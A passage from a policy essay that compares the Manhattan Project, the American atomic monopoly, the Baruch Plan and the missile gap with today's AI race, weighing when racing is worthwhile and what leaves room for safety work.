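safety factor = energy lost as radiation per second ÷ energy released by fusion per second.

If the safety factor is above 1, the hot air loses energy faster than fusion can replace it, and the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the team deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that any two nuclei that met with enough energy would react, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most powerful of the likely ones. The hot air loses energy because fast electrons give off X-rays as they slow down, and these X-rays escape because air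 is transparent to them.

At lower temperatures, the losses were thousands of times larger than the gains. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at around 100 billion degrees, but Wiescher and Langanke note that a bomb heats the air only to a few million degrees. The reaction would also need a large volume of very hot air, because fast particles would escape from a small one and take their energy with them. The team considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to the required temperature would take all the energy from about 1,500 tonnes of fissioned uranium or plutonium. At Trinity about one kilogram of plutonium fissioned, and the team thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy could heat the air in this way. On these figures, Trinity fell short of the required energy by a factor of about 150 million.

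Compton had also worried about hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe addressed this in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020. He explained that ordinary hydrogen in a star takes several billion years to burn even at 20 million degrees, which is too slow for an explosion by a factor of at least 10¹⁷.

Konopinski's team still asked for more research, because the argument was complicated and no satisfactory experiments supported it. Teller told Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, when the calculations rested on longer extrapolations. He was defending the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a reason to make the earlier test look riskier. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge built an accelerator to measure the reactions. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the results showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less often than the team had assumed.

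### The story of "three in a million"

The well-known story that Compton was willing to accept a small risk of destroying the world comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. In her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations put it slightly lower.

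Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton kept worrying about the question because he never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. The physicists were calculating rates of energy gain and loss, which don't give a probability, so it is hard to see where a figure like three in a million came from, and it is probably unreliable. But if Bethe is right, Compton, the official who had to weigh the danger, never saw the best evidence about it.

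A calculation can't justify such a threshold by itself, because it may contain a mistake. Suppose a calculation puts the risk at three in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 13 in a million (0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 1,000), and most of it comes from the possible error.

Ord's example of such an error is the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos expected to yield 5 megatons. The scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed so much that the explosion was three times as large as expected. They had worked on that calculation for much longer than on the one about the atmosphere. Ord also objects that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review, and that the scientists had a reason to want a reassuring answer.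 He suggests that the project could have asked a second group to work on the problem independently, or set up a "red team" to make the best case against going ahead.

This criticism is fairer than Zhao's version of the story. The physicists who knew most about the problem did not think the July 1945 test risked igniting the atmosphere. Fermi took bets on it, but as a joke. Bethe told Horgan that his worry that morning was whether the bomb's initiator, which he had helped design, would work. The case does support a concern about who checks such judgments, because a few people inside the project decided on everyone's behalf that the test was safe, and nobody outside could examine their reasons.

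### Whether a closer race would have cut the work short

The people in charge believed the race was very close. Compton had warned that Germany might be ahead only weeks before Oppenheimer brought him Teller's question about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but he still took it seriously. In Buck's article, Compton says it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the end of mankind. He said this long after the war, when he no longer faced that choice, but the scientists did make the calculations during the war. Only a handful of theorists worked on them, while the rest of the project continued at full speed.

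Experiments would have taken much longer than the calculation. According to Wiescher and Langanke, Compton wrote in his memoir that he and Oppenheimer concluded in 1942 that they needed more experiments to be sure. Nobody measured the nitrogen reaction before the Trinity test. The theorists may have felt that their pessimistic assumptions made a measurement unnecessary, and later results bore them out. If the calculation had been inconclusive instead of reassuring, the project's leaders would have had to choose between testing the bomb anyway and waiting for an accelerator, perhaps for years. A leader who thought Germany was ahead would have found waiting very hard.

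The atomic bomb project is evidence that a race leaves room for safety work that takes few resources and that a few people can do alongside their main work. Most of the testing proposed in American AI bills in 2025 is of this kind. The bomb project never faced a long wait for evidence, so it doesn't show whether a race would leave room for one.

### Starting a race and continuing it

An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls the American sprint a mistake in one sense. There was no German bomb to deter, and the Manhattan Project brought nuclear weapons forward and gave Soviet spies something to steal, so the Soviet Union got its own bomb much sooner. The project also took 0.4% of America's national income in 1944, which could have gone to the rest of the war. The article says that Einstein and Szilard later described their part in it as the greatest mistake of their lives.

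The article also says that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany. Ord agrees, because Germany had political support for uranium research early on and could have afforded a large programme. When asked why he hadn't kept quiet about his discovery, Frisch answered that "we were at war, and the idea was reasonably obvious". Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail, but he could not have known that in 1939.

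A rough rule shows why both judgments can be right. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy will get the bomb if you don't race, *D* the harm if it alone has one, and *C* the harm that racing does by bringing the weapon forward. If racing prevents the enemy's monopoly, it is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, or in other words when

*p* > *C* ÷ *D*.

If a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been ten times as bad as an earlier start to the nuclear arms race, then racing made sense as long as the chance of a German bomb was above 10%. In 1941 almost anyone would have put the chance higher, since German scientists had discovered fission and Britain had just concluded that a bomb was feasible. By December 1944 the chance was close to zero, so this reasoning no longer justified racing.

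The rule applies only to the German threat, and by then the government had other reasons. But the decision to start a race doesn't settle whether to continue it. Frisch and Peierls argued in their 1940 memorandum that no shelter would give effective protection against a German bomb, so Britain needed its own as a "counter-threat". A country that only wants to deter its enemy doesn't have to finish first, provided it isn't far behind. The memorandum was therefore a good argument for having a programme, but a weaker one for racing regardless of the consequences.

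By the time the evidence about Germany arrived, stopping would also have saved very little. The project had spent less than 1% of its eventual cost when Groves took over, and most of the rest went into factories. Ord gives the example of the gaseous diffusion plant, which enriched uranium. It took 27% of the whole budget, and 89% of its cost was construction. Once such a plant exists, running it costs little compared with building it. So an official who, unlike Byrnes, ignored the money already spent could still sensibly decide in 1944 to finish a project he would have refused to start in 1942 had he known the truth about Germany.

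An AI developer that had already built its data centres would be in a similar position. If it learned that its rival was much further behind than it had thought, it would already have spent most of the money, and its customers and investors would still want the next model.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends that governments gather more intelligence before they sprint, and judge it soberly. That would help them decide whether to start, but it may help less in deciding whether to continue, because in 1944 the intelligence was right and the project still went on. Something similar happened with the missile gap of the late 1950s. The Army and the Navy doubted that the Soviet Union was ahead, but the government sidelined them. Better intelligence proved them right in 1961, and the United States kept building missiles anyway.

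A government that speeds up AI development because it fears China could say in advance what evidence would lead it to slow down, and who would be free to ask whether it should. Joseph Rotblat, the one scientist who resigned from Los Alamos over evidence that Germany had abandoned its bomb program, had to keep his reasons to himself.

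## Where the atomic comparison fails for AI

The United States could not use its lead over Germany because it did not know it had one. AI developers can roughly measure their leads, which should help a developer that wants to slow down. Other differences between the two races make slowing down harder, or make a slowdown of a few months less useful.

### What rivals can see and copy

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the early politics of the bomb with AI and notes that governments guarded their nuclear secrets heavily, while AI research is international and largely public.

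Unreleased AI models are harder to detect than nuclear tests, which leave traces in the air that a plane can pick up. According to the National Security Archive, the American weather plane that led to the discovery of the first Soviet test took off five days after the explosion. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, a history of American forecasts of the Soviet bomb, observes that forecasters still have to work around secrets, which now belong to companies rather than armies.

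Germany learned almost nothing from the American project, so an American pause would not have slowed it. AI developers that trail the leader learn from it even when it hides its methods. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it had built o1, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model.

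The fact that a bomb was feasible was a secret of the same kind. Ord considers it one of the most important secrets of the war, because governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might never work. The Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, when its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again immediately after Hiroshima showed that a bomb would work.

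Ord expects that even if an AI developer were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Its rivals would then be just behind, leaving almost no time for safety work. He therefore thinks safety research has to proceed alongside the work that makes AI more powerful, rather than wait until a developer has built up a lead.

Arbel and Tokson concede that countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest details on advanced chips. These leads rest on factories, capital and practical know-how, which are hard to copy, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers, products and hired researchers. But the best AI models run on chips made with this lithography, so America's lead in compute may outlast its lead in models. Parrack's case for pacing relies on it doing so.

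### What the winner would win

An atomic bomb harms its target, while a misaligned AI system could harm the country that built it. Getting the bomb first would have protected the United States from a German monopoly, but building superintelligence before China would not protect it from its own system if that system were misaligned.

This changes when racing is worthwhile, because its harms now include the chance that the winner's own rushed system causes a disaster. Suppose rushing adds 20 percentage points to that chance, and the disaster would be as bad as the rival's victory. Racing is then worthwhile only if the rival would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of winning. If the disaster would be three times as bad, the threshold is 60%.

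A leader that believed its own AI could cause a serious accident would have a selfish reason to slow down that the Manhattan Project lacked. But it might not believe this. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI's accident risks are subtle and can sound fantastic, whereas everyone could see what a bomb had done to Hiroshima. Arbel and Tokson quote the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who wants the armed forces to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough" outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than an American accident can still reasonably invoke the bomb race. But the AI race carries the danger of an accident as well as that of a rival's victory, which was the main danger in the bomb race, and a lead protects against an accident only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety.

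It is also unclear what finishing first would mean. Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (Astral Codex Ten, written before GPT-5) that people remember the nuclear race because the bomb was all or nothing. America's enemies did not have a slightly worse bomb that could destroy half a city. He thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind has somewhat worse AI rather than none. Nobody now asks who won the race for electricity or the car, since every developed country has both.

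If Alexander is right, slowing down does little harm. He allows one exception, a "hard takeoff", in which AI passes a threshold and improves itself so fast that a country six months behind one evening is hopelessly behind the next morning. But alignment would then matter even more, because nobody would have time to fix the system at one level before it reached a far higher one. Alexander objects that people are inconsistent when they dismiss alignment on the grounds that AI is an ordinary technology, then refuse to delay for it because the race is vital.

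This answers those people well, but it doesn't address a takeoff that lasts months rather than one night. Developers would then have some time to test each model, and a lead of a few months could still bring a large military advantage. Aschenbrenner expects something like this, and the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic makes it harder to dismiss than it was when Alexander wrote.

The bomb was also less of an all-or-nothing technology than he suggests. When the Soviet Union tested its first device, the United States already had more than 100 bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra bombs add little once a country can be sure of striking back after a surprise attack. They see no such limit for AI, so neither the leader nor the follower would reach a point where it could safely stop competing.

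The blogger Gwern asks in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what the winner would do next. If the United States built human-level AI a year before China, and China responded with a crash programme, America could use that year to sabotage Chinese laboratories, seek a United Nations ban backed by air strikes, share the technology, or simply enjoy fast economic growth until China caught up. Gwern wants advocates of racing to say which option they have in mind and why a government would choose it. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the same question once they had no real rival in Germany or Japan.

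Aschenbrenner proposes using part of the lead for safety work and then offering China a deal. That work could make the American system safe, but China's system, arriving a year later, might not be. To reduce that risk, the leader would have to share its methods or persuade China to wait. Arbel and Tokson argue that the only lasting victory would be to disable the rival permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation, which few people who talk about winning the race say they want.

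### Knowing when to stop, and who could

After the Trinity test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that the bomb worked. Martin and Halina contrast this with AI, where researchers don't agree on how they would recognise general intelligence. Alignment also has no equivalent of the single ratio that physicists had to calculate when they worried about igniting the atmosphere, so a company that paused for safety work might not know when it had finished.

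One could reply that the calculation about the atmosphere was only a small part of nuclear safety. The larger part was preventing nuclear war, and no test can show that anyone has finished that either. Martin and Halina similarly say that the project succeeded at building a weapon but much less clearly at managing it. This makes the bomb more like AI, but it gives no reason to think the safety work can be completed within a short lead.

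The two races also differ in who could call a halt. In 1944 the president could have stopped the whole American programme with one order. Today several companies would have to stop, and they have customers and shareholders. Martin and Halina's point about incentives still holds, because AI experts work for rival businesses rather than for one government with one goal. Their cost comparison is out of date. They observed in about 2019 that no AI project came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, which they put at about $30 billion in today's money, but Alexander puts the cost of training GPT-6 alone at $25 billion or more.

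Private development also has a safety advantage, because staff are freer to speak publicly. Rotblat had to hide his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project, while more than 1,200 employees of AI companies could publish a statement about pacing AI development. A state project like the one the U.S.-China Commission recommended would make it easier to order a slowdown, but would probably make it harder for staff to argue for one.

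### The American monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The postwar race with the Soviet Union is a better comparison for AI than the wartime race with Germany, because the United States knew it was ahead and its rival was copying it. The first American test was on July 16, 1945, and the first Soviet test was on August 29, 1949. That lead of just over 49 months was at least six times America's present lead over China in AI.

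American officials needed to know how long their atomic monopoly would last. Gordin considers this an easier forecast than one about advanced AI, because the officials had a single rival and already knew how to build the weapon. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), written in June 1945, contained one of the earliest and best forecasts. It estimated that other nations might need three or four years after the first demonstration to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw even if America kept working hard.

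Most later forecasts were worse. The table adds others from Gordin and from Zaidi and Dafoe, and one from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | Others could catch up within four years | By 1948 |
| June 1945 | Franck and colleagues | Three to four years after the first demonstration | August 1948 to August 1949 |
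| October 1945 | Leo Szilard | Six years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Leslie Groves | 15 to 20 years, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Five years | 1951 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1953 |

Szilard had been on Franck's committee, yet four months later he gave Congress a longer estimate. Groves knew more about the American project than anyone, and his estimate was the least accurate. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer monopoly. One of the secrets Groves knew was that the United States and its partners had secured 97% of the world's known uranium. He did not foresee that the Soviets would find more uranium, or that Stalin would force a ruined economy to prioritize the bomb.

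Groves had also asked the companies that built his factories. A senior DuPont official told him the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like Hanford (Houghton, 2014, in *(W)Archives*). In 1948 Groves wrote that even with a complete set of American blueprints, the Soviets could not make a bomb within ten years of the end of the war, but they made one in four. Houghton calls this mistake mirror-imaging, because Groves assumed the Soviets would have to do everything the American way.

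The CIA had evidence that should have changed its mind. Steury describes reports from early 1947 that a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. That was at least six times what the United States produced in a year. Calcium this pure was used to extract uranium metal, and 30 tons a month could yield up to 60 tons of uranium. The analysts instead trusted pre-war geological surveys, which showed that the Soviets had too little ore. People who infer China's AI prospects from its shortage of chips could make a similar mistake.

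On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, the CIA repeated its estimate of mid-1953 for the first Soviet bomb. A government that had planned around that date in July 1948 would have expected 60 more months of the US monopoly but had only 14. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director later argued that the agency had been wrong by only a "few months". He could argue this because the estimate had also mentioned mid-1950.

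Gordin blames some of the confusion on vague questions. "Five years" could mean five years until a working reactor, a first test or a large stockpile, and people kept saying it from 1945 to 1949 instead of reducing the number as time passed. Estimates of China's lag in AI have the same weakness when they don't specify which ability China is supposed to match.

### What Fuchs was worth

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist who had fled to Britain, where he began passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. He joined the Manhattan Project in 1943 and worked at Los Alamos from August 1944. According to Ord, the Soviets received a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb from him in October 1945. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* says that his material, combined with other sources, helped them build what was effectively a copy of the American design.

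Ord reports that historians often credit Soviet spying as a whole with saving one to two years. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* estimates six months to two years for Fuchs alone. On Ord's figures, the monopoly would otherwise have lasted 61 to 73 months, so spying shortened it by a fifth to a third. The Soviet scientists later insisted that the stolen papers had left them many questions to solve. They also still needed uranium, reactors and factories, which spying could not supply.

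Stolen AI model weights would cost the leader far more of its lead, because they are a finished product rather than a blueprint.

The Americans also didn't know how much information they were losing. MI5 investigated Fuchs after he returned to Britain in 1946 and found nothing incriminating, and he went on spying until 1949. Censorship could even help the Soviets. According to Ord, the official American report on the bomb, published in August 1945, contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, a problem that can shut a reactor down. Censors removed the sentence from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, and the omission alerted them to the problem's importance.

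Franck and colleagues suggested a way to extend the lead. If a race was inevitable, they wrote, America should delay showing the bomb to the world, so that other countries would join the race reluctantly and "on the basis of guesswork". America could use the time to build a large stockpile. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that part of this argument was missing from the version published in 1946.

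An AI company could try the same kind of delay by keeping a breakthrough like o1 to itself.

### The attempt at international control

The monopoly gave the United States time to seek an agreement, as Aschenbrenner hopes a lead in AI would. Byrnes, by then secretary of state, came to support seeking one in late 1945, after finding that the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets. In March 1946 a State Department committee proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread the plants among several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the agreement collapsed.

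Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan that June, made it tougher. No country could veto the punishment of violators, and the Soviets would have to open their uranium resources to a survey first, while America would give up its bombs only at the end. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Every country would destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect, the veto would stay, and each country would punish its own violators.

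On December 30, 1946, a United Nations commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Department of Energy's *International Control* calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947, about 32 months before the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* instead treats that test as the event that closed the window for agreement.

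The United States still had time, but neither side trusted the other to keep its promises after receiving concessions. Zaidi and Dafoe think the talks failed for enough reasons that no single change would have saved them, and that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. They also warn against reading too much into one case, especially one from the start of the Cold War. Still, this case is evidence against the idea that a government can get far ahead and then expect its rival to accept a deal.

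The Americans did not use their lead to slow down. They had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 two years later. The first Soviet atomic test then prompted them to develop the hydrogen bomb, which they first tested in November 1952. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* puts the first Soviet thermonuclear test nine months later. Ord notes that most of the energy in that test came from fission, and that the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb followed in 1955. The second American lead therefore lasted either nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb, and was shorter than the first in both cases.

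In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that America could keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen replies that being first did matter in the Second World War, though coming second or third may have mattered much less in the Cold War. The United States was never at war with the Soviet Union during its monopoly, and losing the monopoly did not mean losing everything. That offers some reassurance to a leader considering using its lead for safety work in peacetime.

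### The missile gap

In the late 1940s the Americans overestimated their lead over the Soviet Union. Ten years later they were ahead again but thought they were behind. The Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

American analysts could not see inside Soviet factories, so they estimated what the Soviets might build if they tried. One forecast, in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, set out several possible Soviet programmes. Under the two larger ones, the Soviets would have enough missiles by the start of 1961 to threaten the bases of America's nuclear bombers. The Soviets could have built such a force but had chosen not to. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but judged the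 long-range missile programme more accurately because they started from different assumptions.

The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the agency's estimates contributed to the scare but didn't cause it. It puts more of the blame on how officials, legislators and the public reacted to the Soviet successes of 1957. This explanation is plausible, though the CIA had its own reputation to protect. Sputnik proved that the Soviets could build a powerful rocket, and people took it as evidence that the Soviets had built hundreds.

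A good benchmark score can mislead in the same way, as the reaction to Kimi K3 showed. A government that wrongly concludes from one impressive release that it has lost its lead may speed up when it still has time for safety work.

In September 1961, better information led to a "sharp downward revision" in the estimate of Soviet launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers was above the four missiles that Emery-Xu and colleagues count but well below America's 40, so the United States had been racing to catch up when it was already ahead.
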